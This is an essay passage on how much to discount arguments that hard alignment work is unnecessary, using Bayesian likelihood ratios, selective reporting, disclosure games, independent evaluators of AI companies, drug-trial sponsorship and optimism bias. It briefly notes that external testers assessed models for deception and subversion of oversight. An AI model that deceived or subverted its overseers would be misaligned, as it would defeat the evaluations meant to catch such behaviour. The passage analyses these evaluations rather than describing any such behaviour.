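The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows how it arises in studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and reached different tumour counts. In 1990 seven experts resorted to majority votes. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then protect the public too little, while calling them all malignant may lead regulators to impose needless costs on industry. Since some growths are ambiguous, the pathologist has to consider which mistake would be worse.

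Douglas distinguishes this from seeing something because one wants to see it. The consequences of a mistake can properly affect how much evidence people demand, but they are not evidence about the livers. Likewise, neither the prospect of a catastrophe nor the prospect of a cure for cancer changes how hard alignment is.

Some philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey, thought scientists should not weigh the consequences of being wrong when judging a theory. On one version of this view, scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to act on it. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about the strength of the evidence, so scientists would still have to weigh those consequences. A funder doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it has to act whichever side is right.

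### When dropping the work pays

Suppose a funder is considering whether to drop a programme of hard alignment work. Dropping it pays only if

P(work needed) × share of the loss averted × loss < cost of the work

where the share averted is the part of the loss that the programme would prevent if it turned out to be needed. Say that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as the programme and that the programme would avert 1% of it. If the work is needed, it is worth 10 times its cost. It is therefore worth keeping whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds 10%, and the funder should drop it only if they are more than 90% confident that it is unnecessary.

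| Confidence that the work is unnecessary | Expected benefit of the work, as a multiple of its cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 | Drop it |
| 95% | 0.5 | Drop it |
| 90% | 1 | Either |
| 85% | 1.5 | Keep it |

A discount for bias that cuts the funder's confidence that the work is unnecessary from 95% to 85% reverses the decision. A discount that cuts it from 99% to 95% makes the work five times as likely to be needed, but the funder should still drop the work. So the funder often doesn't need an exact discount, as long as they know which side of the threshold their confidence ends up on.

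The threshold depends as much on the share of the loss the programme would avert as on the size of the loss. If the programme would avert 10% of the loss, the threshold falls to 1%, and the funder needs to be 99% confident that the work is unnecessary before stopping. If it would avert only 0.1%, the work barely covers its cost even when it is certainly needed. Someone as pessimistic about research as MIRI could therefore think the danger is enormous and still prefer to spend money on something else.

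### Whether extreme stakes justify any precaution

If the loss is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero. Suppose human extinction would be a million times as bad as the cost of the programme, and the programme would avert 1% of that loss if the work is needed. The funder would then need to be more than 99.99% confident that the work is unnecessary before stopping. No argument about how hard alignment is could reasonably make anyone that confident. The same reasoning would support almost any other precaution with a small chance of helping, which suggests that the reasoning is flawed.

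The calculation leaves out what else the money and researchers could do. Douglas makes a related point about dioxins, that it is implausible to care about only one kind of error. If the alternative would reduce the risk of the same catastrophe, the size of the loss multiplies both benefits and so doesn't affect which is larger. Suppose the research has a 10% chance of being needed and would then avert 1% of the loss, for an expected 0.1%. Equally expensive defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks might have a 50% chance of being needed and avert 0.5% of it, for an expected 0.25%. The defences are then the better choice whether the loss is a thousand or a billion times the cost.

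High stakes can even be a reason to go faster. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI, but warns against letting this become an excuse for recklessness.

This reply answers the objection when one precaution competes with another, but it does not show that the total spent on precautions should be small. A company that moves its researchers from alignment to a new shopping feature gives up protection against a catastrophe and gets no such protection in return, so the size of the loss still counts.

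### Counting the same doubt twice

A reader with all these reasons for doubt can easily count one of them twice. This often happens with a base rate, which is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true. Suppose that in other fields 20% of claims that a hard problem was easy proved correct. Many of the people who made those claims also hoped they were true, which is probably one reason so many were wrong, so the 20% already includes the effect of ordinary wishful thinking. A reader who starts there and halves the odds because the latest author is hopeful too ends at 11% and has counted the same bias twice. A further discount for wishful thinking makes sense only if this author has more to gain than the earlier ones did. If the author has less to gain, the reader should go above 20%.

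It is also possible to count surprise twice by mistake. Suppose Eleanor gives opera a 5% chance of being best for welfare. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Oliver is biased and would recommend opera whatever the truth, and a 50% chance that he would recommend it only if it were best. His recommendation is then twice as likely if opera is best as if it isn't, so her estimate should rise from 5% to about 10%. She should also become about 95% sure that he is biased, because such an improbable claim comes from bias much more often than from the truth. But if she redid the calculation as though she had known that 95% all along, the likelihood ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.05 and her estimate would return to roughly 5%. She should judge how far to trust Oliver from what she knew about him before he made the claim.

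High stakes justify a strict threshold for dropping the work, but also lowering the probability that it is unnecessary "to be safe" counts the stakes twice. A funder who is 95% confident that the work is unnecessary, but calls it 85% because extinction would be so terrible, will keep paying for work they should drop. The threshold for dropping it is a 10% chance that the work is needed, which already allows for how terrible extinction would be.

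## How to calculate the discount

Unbiased people also make mistakes, but Eleanor assumed that Oliver was either biased or infallible. Suppose someone with no stake in the answer investigates whether the hard work of alignment is unnecessary. If it is unnecessary, they find a sound-looking argument for that conclusion 80% of the time. If it isn't, they still find one 20% of the time, because the evidence is hard to interpret. As with the auditor's test, the likelihood ratio is 4, so a reader who starts out 20% confident in the conclusion ends up 50% confident after seeing the argument.

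Some authors, however, would produce such an argument whether or not the claim was true, because they want to believe it or because someone pays them to defend it. Let b be the probability that a given author is committed in this way. The argument then turns up with probability

b + (1 − b) × 0.8 if the claim is true, and

b + (1 − b) × 0.2 if the claim is false.

If b is 0.2, 20 out of every 100 authors would make the case whether or not the claim is true. Of the other 80, 64 would make it if the claim is true and 16 would if it is false. That gives totals of 84 if the claim is true and 36 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio falls to 2.33 and the reader ends up about 37% confident in the claim.

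| b | Chance of the argument if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader who starts at 20% ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 2.33 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

Even a small chance of bias calls for a large discount. Unbiased authors seldom make a good case for a false claim, so a few biased authors can produce most of the good cases for it. When b is 0.2, biased authors produce 20 of the 36 good cases.

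The discount reduces the ratio most for strong arguments, because the ratio can never exceed 1/b. Even if the claim were false, committed authors alone would produce the argument with probability b. Suppose unbiased authors would find an argument 99% of the time if the claim were true and 1% of the time if it were false. Its ratio would be 99, but a 20% chance of bias cuts that to about 4.8. These values of b are only illustrations, and experiments on how far interests distort judgement are a better basis for choosing b.

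### The hired arguer

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, describes someone whose b is 1. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever person, who will argue that the diamond is in the hirer's box. The arguer writes that conclusion at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with true observations that favour box B, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The arguer leaves out anything that favours box A. Yudkowsky points out that the higher bid determined the conclusion, so nothing the arguer adds above it can make it better evidence of where the diamond is. By contrast, a curious person who listed all the signs before writing down an estimate would have written a different estimate if the signs had been different.

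*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023), a pseudonymous reply by dkl9, objects that convincing arguments are hard to make, and that for many false claims a clever person with ordinary resources couldn't make one. This objection is right, and the calculation can allow for it. If committed authors succeed 95% of the time when the claim is true and 70% of the time when it is false, a reader who is certain of the bias ends at 25%, not 20%. The gap between the two success rates grows as readers get better at spotting bad arguments. It is probably small for questions such as how far results from present AI systems will carry over to stronger ones, because errors there are seldom obvious.

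Bias that is equally strong whether or not the claim is true can bring the ratio down to 1 but no lower, so it can't take a reader below the prior. The ratio can fall below 1 if people argue harder when they know they are wrong. Yudkowsky suggests that owners who fear their box is empty might bid more for the arguer's help. Suppose companies paid for reassuring arguments 90% of the time when alignment was hard and 60% of the time when it was easy. The ratio would be two-thirds, and a reader's probability that alignment is easy would drop from 20% to 14%. This is more than bias, because the companies' decision to pay reveals something they know about how hard alignment is.

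### Ten attempts and one published argument

An argument can also mislead when its author is unbiased, because readers may be seeing only the successes among many attempts. Suppose ten unbiased people each try to make the case that hard alignment work is unnecessary, and the public sees only a success. If the claim is false, each person fails with probability 0.8, so all ten fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. At least one sound-looking argument therefore appears about 89% of the time if the claim is false, and almost always if it is true. The likelihood ratio is about 1.12, which raises a reader's probability that the claim is true only from 20% to 22%.

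With n attempts the ratio is

(1 − 0.2^n) / (1 − 0.8^n).

Two attempts reduce the reader's final probability from 50% to 40%. Five reduce it to 27%, the same reduction that a 50% chance of bias in a single author would cause.

Even if Garriga-Alonso reasoned perfectly, his post may have reached its readers through a search of this kind. Many alignment researchers must have asked whether current methods are enough. Most of those who answered no kept working, which isn't news, but a researcher who quits because the problem looks solved gets an article. To judge the strength of his argument, a reader should therefore ask how many other people considered the same question, as well as what he stood to gain.

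The 89% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one person's success tells us nothing about another's. But researchers in the same field read the same papers and talk to each other. If all ten would rely on the same experiment and reach the same verdict, they amount to one attempt, and a success takes the reader back up to 50%. If they are equally likely to think alike or independently, the reader ends at about 29%. Shared thinking makes it less likely that somebody will come up with a persuasive case for a false claim, but it also means that several published arguments from people who think alike should count for little more than one.

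The 22% also assumes that readers would have seen only one argument no matter how many of the ten succeeded, as when a press office picks the best. If everyone who succeeded would have published, and only one did, the reader also learns that the other nine failed, which is much worse for the claim. Even with only three attempts, one success and two failures give a ratio of 1/4, which lowers the reader's probability from 20% to 6%.

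### How the same true statement can mean different things

Filtered evidence is evidence that someone has selected before the reader sees it. Yudkowsky's sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), illustrates it with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

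| How the speaker chose | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picked those three flips before tossing the coin | 8 | 89% |
| Names three heads whenever there are at least three | 1.42 | 59% |
| Names every head, so the other seven were tails | 1/16 | 6% |

Readers face the same problem when a company lists three safety tests its model passed. They need to know how many tests the company ran and how it chose those three. Otherwise, they can confirm that the model passed all three and still not know whether that is good news.

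Yudkowsky warns against using filtering as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. People annoyed by an argument against their view usually know their own side's best points already. They have no reason to think that unseen evidence would save their view, so the blue stamp on box B still counts as evidence. People should worry most about filtering when they are new to a subject and have heard only one side.

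### When silence counts against a claim

Economists have studied what to conclude when an interested party can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Suppose a company has tested a model, scored it from 1 to 5, and can publish or withhold the score. If the company publishes nothing, a reader might guess 3, the average. But a company with a 4 or a 5 would do better by publishing, so a silent company must have a 3 or less, and the reader's guess falls to 2. A company with a 3 would now rather publish too. The same reasoning then applies to a company with a 2, so only a company with a 1 has any reason to stay silent.

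*Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) lists ways this "unraveling" can fail: readers may not know which way the company wants to push them, publishing may hurt the company, or readers may not know whether it has any evidence to publish. All of these apply to AI companies, which want to look safe to regulators and powerful to investors, have trade secrets to protect, and run many tests that outsiders never hear about.

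The weight a reader gives to silence should therefore depend on how strongly they expected to see something. Suppose a test would favour a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and the company publishes only a favourable result. A reader who is sure that the company ran the test, and sees no result, should lower their probability that the claim is true from 20% to 6%. If there was only a 50% chance that the company ran the test, the reader should lower it to 14%, and if there was a 10% chance, to 19%. Rappoport proves more generally that, whatever evidence the company really has, readers who believe it has more will be more sceptical of what it shows them. Rappoport cites a similar pattern in criminal trials, where jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

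A reader should put the probability of a claim below the prior only if evidence that would probably have accompanied a true claim is missing. If an author says that current methods have solved deception in AI models, and works at a company that could easily have tested this, readers can reasonably ask for the results. Missing results count much less against the same claim in a blog post by someone who has left the field and has no models to test.

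### What competition between interested parties achieves

Listening to people on every side does not necessarily spare readers this guesswork. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, when those parties can support their claims with verifiable facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker reasons strategically, knows enough about the relevant facts and knows what the parties want. Such a person can listen to one interested party and draw the right conclusion from what that party leaves out. But competition is not generally enough to protect a decision maker who lacks that knowledge or takes what the parties say at face value.

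Competition helps more if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side then wants to reveal whatever another wants to hide. Competition also helps more if the decision maker is trying to promote the parties' welfare, because a party that would suffer from a bad decision has a reason to reveal the facts that would prevent it. In these cases the decision maker needs less prior knowledge and strategic skill. Milgrom and Roberts found that in other settings, good decisions require both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

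Courts rely on opposed interests. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers, one for each side, are almost as good as one curious inquirer, but adds that real problems often have more than two sides.

The debate about alignment does not meet these conditions well. AI companies compete for customers, but they would all gain if governments believed that ordinary methods were enough. A company might expose a fault in a rival's model, but it has little reason to expose one that its own models share. Critics outside the companies have opposing interests and can point out bad reasoning, but they usually can't supply a test result that a company has kept private. Politicians who hear from both groups may not know which tests exist, so competition does not reliably protect them.

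### Filtering one's own evidence

A person can also be their own hired arguer. In *The Bottom Line*, a driver hears the brakes squeal, doesn't want to pay for new ones and looks for reasons the car might not need them. Yudkowsky says the driver's chances of survival depend on the rule that chose the conclusion, "Never repair anything expensive," and not on the quality of those reasons.

A researcher who wants to leave alignment can do the ten-person search alone. She thinks of an argument that the work is unnecessary, finds a flaw, thinks of another, and stops at the first one she can't fault. If that was her seventh attempt, the six failures were evidence against the conclusion, but she may remember only the seventh. Keeping a written list of the arguments she rejected would help.

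*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, objects that everyone reaches a conclusion by intuition, looks for reasoning that supports it and then checks the reasoning. It argues that the harm from bias occurs during the checking.

This seems true of most people, but it doesn't conflict with Yudkowsky's main point. A conclusion that came first may still depend on the evidence, since intuition can respond to evidence too. The researcher's b is the probability that she would have reached the same answer whatever the evidence. She can estimate it by asking what she would have done if a check had gone badly. Her b is low if she would have dropped the conclusion and high if she would have looked for another argument.

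Yudkowsky intends the essay as a caution about one's own thinking, not a way to dismiss opponents. If the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime, because clever arguers can also say true things.

### What makes the discount smaller

An author's motives matter only for the parts of an argument that readers have to take on trust. Suppose an argument with a ratio of 4 has two parts, each with a ratio of 2. A reader has fully checked one part and has to trust the author for the other, which an unbiased person would produce 80% of the time if the claim were true and 40% if it were false. If b is 0.5, discounting only the unchecked part leaves a combined ratio of about 2.6 and raises the reader's probability for the claim from 20% to 39%. Discounting the whole argument would raise it only to 27%. But checking that a fact is true doesn't show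 that the author chose it fairly, as the coin flips illustrate, so the checked part deserves its full weight only if the reader also knows what the author left out.

A machine-checked proof needs no discount for motive, because the checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. The chance of seeing a valid proof of a false statement is zero, no matter how biased the author is or how many proofs they attempt, and facts the author left out can't invalidate a valid proof. But the proof covers only its exact statement. If someone proves that a training method produces honest models under certain assumptions, readers still need to consider the author's motive when they judge whether real training meets those assumptions.

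For most arguments about alignment, other safeguards matter more. One is for a company to name a test and a pass mark before it has any results, so that it can't try ten tests and report only the best. In the example above, a pass would then have a ratio of 4 instead of 1.12. The company could still name a test that almost any model would pass, so readers also need to know how often a misaligned model would fail it.

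Publishing failed attempts can help even more. Suppose all ten people who tried to argue that the work is unnecessary reported what happened. If five succeeded, the reader's estimate would stay at 20%. Six successes would raise it to 80%, and four would lower it to 1.5%. If only the best argument were public, the estimate would end at 22% in every case. Real attempts overlap, so the real changes would be smaller, but readers would still learn a great deal from the failures.

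### Independent assessors

AI companies hold much of the evidence about their models and will not publish all of it. An independent assessor can examine it for the public, but even one with full access adds nothing if they approve of everything. If b is 0.5 for a company's own favourable report and 0.1 for an assessor's, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.5 to about 2.9, and the reader's final probability is 42% instead of 27%.

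In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories.

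METR had already disagreed publicly with Anthropic in May, when it reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report about the danger of models automating AI research (METR, 2026). The section concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but METR found that the section did not adequately support that conclusion. The review shows that METR does not always approve Anthropic's work, so a favourable finding from METR carries some weight.

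Readers saw much less of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions and tell readers that they depended on redacted material. One conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an anonymous summary, lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe.

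A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied in December that the company could not provide the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

These redactions are less suspicious than a company's silence about a test, because METR saw the hidden evidence and could take it into account, and a rule that protects trade secrets may cover good and bad news alike. Readers therefore have little reason to assume that the missing pages contradict the conclusions. But they can't check the conclusions themselves, so they have to apply whatever discount they think METR's judgement deserves. A more worrying gap is that, according to Bot Mutiny, before METR had reached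 any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. No outsider completed that check, so readers can't rely on METR's judgement here. How much the dropped check should count against Anthropic depends on how likely an innocent explanation is.

METR's independence also has limits. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment, but that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged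 that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

As Gyges says, METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but it can still inform the public, as the review in May did. The more serious problem for readers is that METR needs Anthropic's goodwill, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. A reader should set METR's b well below the company's but above zero.

Redactions sometimes remove less than they did in November. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in the report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except in the cases it noted, so readers have less to take on trust.

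In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, proposed a general standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Outsiders should see as much of the evidence as possible and form their own views. This would also let them judge the evaluators, making it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that redactions make complete transparency impossible. METR's November assessment still fell well short of this standard, because Anthropic removed so much of the most important evidence.

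OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The outside teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, they assessed areas including deception, the subversion of oversight and offensive hacking.

Several assessors help most if they use different methods and would publish whatever they found. METR has assessed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot in its methods could affect its findings on both. Two favourable reports from METR should therefore persuade a reader less than one from METR and one from an equally good assessor that uses different methods.

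## How far interest has been measured to distort judgement

Nobody has measured b for people who write about alignment, where b is the chance that an author would argue for a conclusion whether or not it was true. But in medicine and public construction, researchers can compare what interested parties reported with what other people found or with what later happened. These comparisons give a rough idea of how large b might be.

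### The same drugs under different sponsors

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

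Lundh and colleagues checked whether the sponsored studies were badly made. They found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they allocated patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and the sponsored studies were better at keeping people from knowing who was getting which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often, so a reader who checked only the methods would have missed the bias.

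We can convert the ratio of 1.27 into a value of b by assuming that half of independent studies favour the product. About 64% of sponsored studies would then favour it. That would happen if 27% of sponsored studies were certain to favour the product and the rest were as likely to as independent studies, so b would be 0.27. It would be 0.18 if 40% of independent studies were favourable, and about 0.4 if 60% were.

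Part of that gap may be innocent, because companies choose which drugs to test. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. A company could honestly get a high success rate by testing only its most promising drugs.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials that Wyeth did not fund alone. Three trials are too few to prove anything, so Oostrom collected 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

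On average, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker was involved in the trial, which is about half the average advantage that drugs showed over the placebo or the weakest drug they were tested against. The maker's involvement also raised the chance of a statistically significant advantage by 10 percentage points, and the chance that the drug came first in its trial by 28 points.

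Oostrom then tested other explanations. Companies tend to run trials earlier in a drug's life, when results may be unusually good, but adjusting for the time since approval reduced the effect only from 0.17 to 0.14. Adjusting for dose, trial length and the patients' age, sex and initial severity left it at 0.16. The sponsors may still have designed their trials differently in ways not captured in the data.

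Selective publication seems to explain most of the effect. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and the link between results and publication was weaker for other trials. Oostrom used data on 77 unpublished trials to estimate what the complete record would look like. If the sample contained only a quarter of all trials conducted, and the missing ones resembled the known unpublished ones, including them would remove about 90% of the effect. If the sample contained every published trial but only a quarter of the unpublished ones, the reduction would be about half. Oostrom treats these as rough estimates. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, although other rules and habits were changing too.

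Regulators' records show the same kind of filtering. The US Food and Drug Administration judged 15 of 30 trials of four newer antidepressants to be negative, but journals openly reported only seven of those 15 (47%) as negative, according to the University of Oxford's *New review shows improved transparency in antidepressant drug trials*. For older antidepressants, the figure was 11%.

So money seems to have affected which results doctors saw more than how each trial came out. The published record would have misled people even if every researcher had been honest, as happens when the public hears only one of ten attempts to make an argument. A reader who takes b from these trials has therefore already allowed for much of the selection among attempts, and subtracting it again would count it twice.

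Just under half of the treatments in Oostrom's sample were sponsored, so her averages imply that a drug had a significant advantage in roughly 29% of cases with its maker's involvement and 19% without it. They also imply that a drug came first in roughly 54% of cases with its maker's involvement and 26% without it. The table converts these figures to values of b and applies them to an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4.

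| Measure | b | Reader who starts at 20% ends at |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 50% |
| Significant advantage (Oostrom) | 0.12 | 41% |
| Favourable result, if half of independent studies are favourable (Cochrane) | 0.27 | 34% |
| Drug came first in its trial (Oostrom) | 0.38 | 30% |

Oostrom also found that the effect was 39% of the average advantage in comparisons that included trials with no company involvement, but 83% when only companies were involved. The second figure is higher because rival companies pull the results in opposite directions. The gap between two interested camps can therefore make each look more biased than it is.

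### A government that sets its discount in advance

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared forecasts with outcomes for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. Costs exceeded estimates by an average of 24% for roads, 40% for rail and 85% for dams. None of the eight types of project cost less than estimated on average, and forecasts did not become more accurate over the 86 years of data. Rail projects also attracted 34% fewer passengers than forecast. Dan Gardner, who has written a book with Flyvbjerg, describes a larger database of more than 16,000 projects (*Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner*, 2023). He says just under half finished on budget, and only about 8.5% finished both on budget and on time.

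Some of these overruns have causes other than interest. Suppose officials make unbiased but imprecise estimates for ten similar railways and build the one that looks cheapest. They have probably picked one whose cost they underestimated, so it will tend to overrun. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that this may affect their data. They also think badly run projects are less likely to release their figures, which would make the true overruns larger than the data show.

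The UK Treasury corrects for these causes without trying to separate them. *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to assessing spending proposals, requires officials to raise their estimates of cost and time at the outset and lower their estimates of benefits. They should base the adjustment on their own organisation's past errors with similar projects. If they have no such records, they can use the standard percentages in the Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which come from a 2002 study of past projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. For construction costs, officials add 24% for a standard building, such as an office or a prison, and 66% for non-standard civil engineering, such as an innovative railway.

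Officials start with the full percentage and reduce it as they deal with particular risks. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes a non-standard project with an estimated cost of £100 million, to which officials add £66 million. They then spend £10 million to prevent a risk that would have added £30 million. This raises the estimate to £110 million and cuts the adjustment to £36 million, so the total falls from £166 million to £146 million. By the time they award a contract, officials should ideally have reduced the adjustment to 6% for a project of this kind, or 2% for a standard building. Under the guidance, they also need clear evidence that someone has dealt with each risk, and independent verification.

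Cahal Moran, a behavioural economist at the London School of Economics, thinks officials should stop reducing the adjustment in this way. People who were too optimistic about the cost will also be too optimistic about how well they have dealt with the risks. Independent verification helps, but measuring how much optimism remains at each stage is better. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) does this using past projects. It adds 46% to the cost of a road at the first stage, 23% at the second and 20% at the third. For rail the figures are 56%, 33% and 30%. The final figures are far above the Treasury's 6%, which supports Moran's objection.

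There is some evidence that these adjustments work. In the Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note*, from about 2016, estimates that already included adjustments and contingency funds rose by an average of only 7% as projects developed.

But a discount that suits one group of forecasters can be wrong for another. Chapman (2024), in *Revisiting Project Delivery Performance*, examined 228 Swedish road projects and 96 rail projects. The typical road cost 2.7% more than planned and the typical railway 1.8% less. These figures probably differ from Flyvbjerg and Bester's partly because Chapman used medians, which a few disastrous projects barely affect, while Flyvbjerg and Bester used averages. Sweden also has little corruption and an experienced transport agency, so its forecasters may be better. Either way, adding 46% to the cost estimate for a typical Swedish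 road would have made it much less accurate.

For arguments about alignment, the most useful part of the Treasury's system is that the discount does not depend on how biased the forecaster feels. An author can earn a smaller discount by giving their data to a critic.

### Whether wishes alone change beliefs

Most people who hope alignment is easy have no money at stake, unlike drug companies and construction firms. Psychologists have studied whether wanting something to be true is enough to make people believe it.

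Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu mostly failed to find this effect in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995). They showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked them to estimate the chance of drawing one of the colours. People who would win money if that colour came up gave no higher estimates than people who would lose money. In other experiments, people read about contests, such as two parents fighting for custody of a child. Details that made one parent more appealing did not make readers think that parent was more likely to win.

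Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed this research in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). They found a strong effect in one kind of experiment, in which people guess whether the next card from a deck will be marked. People guess "marked" more often when a marked card would win them money. But they found much less evidence that wanting an outcome raises the probability people give it. When the chances are even, people may just guess the outcome they want, without thinking it more likely.

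Later experiments found clearer effects. Before the 2016 presidential election, Ben Tappin, Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay asked 900 Americans who they wanted to win and who they thought would win, then showed them polling evidence. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (2017) reports that people changed their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted. Whether the evidence agreed with their earlier forecast made little difference.

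In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues asked participants to identify visual patterns, some of which meant that they might receive an electric shock. Participants were worse at recognising the patterns linked to a shock, especially when the patterns were harder to read. Paying them to be accurate helped only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. Participants were also worse at recognising patterns that meant losing money, but not patterns that meant winning it.

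These results seem fairly consistent, with wishes mattering more when the evidence is ambiguous and the alternative is unpleasant. A jar of beads leaves little room for interpretation, and missing out on a small prize is not frightening. Evidence about whether present alignment methods will work on much more capable systems is very ambiguous, and the result could be a catastrophe if they don't, so the later experiments are probably the better guide. But people in Engelmann's experiments judged each pattern within moments, whereas a researcher has months to think and colleagues who can object. The experiments are a reason to set b above zero for authors with no money at stake, but they are not enough to estimate its value.

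### Bias or a different starting point

These experiments are hard to design because an unbiased person can behave much like a motivated one. Suppose two readers see a study reporting that current alignment methods fail. Olga began 80% confident that the methods work, and Pia began 20% confident. Both think such a study has a 50% chance of being sound, in which case it reports the truth, and a 50% chance of being flawed, in which case its result is a coin toss.

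Olga should now think there is a 71% chance that the study is flawed, and Pia a 38% chance. Olga will seem to Pia to be making excuses, but in this example neither of them wants a particular result. Olga should suspect the study more because the result surprised her more, and a surprising result is more likely to come from a flawed study. Both should also become less confident that the methods work, with Olga falling from 80% to 57% and Pia from 20% to 8%.

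Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have pointed out that this problem affects much of the research on political bias. When Democrats and Republicans rate the same study differently, the reason may be that they want different things or that they began with different beliefs. The election experiment partly avoided this problem because many people wanted one candidate to win but expected another to. But the researchers could not choose which candidate people wanted, and supporters of different candidates may have trusted polls to different degrees. Engelmann and colleagues had better control because they decided which patterns carried the threat of a shock.

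Readers should therefore be slow to infer bias when an optimist about alignment criticises pessimistic studies more harshly. Stronger evidence of bias would be if the optimist objected to a flaw in an alarming study, then ignored the same flaw in a reassuring one, and had no other reason to treat the two differently. Even then, the optimist's prior beliefs could justify some of the extra scrutiny. Refusing to become any less confident after seeing the alarming study would be harder to excuse.

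### How well people correct for other people's interests

If readers already allowed for bias correctly, they would not need to calculate a discount. Experiments suggest that they often allow too little.

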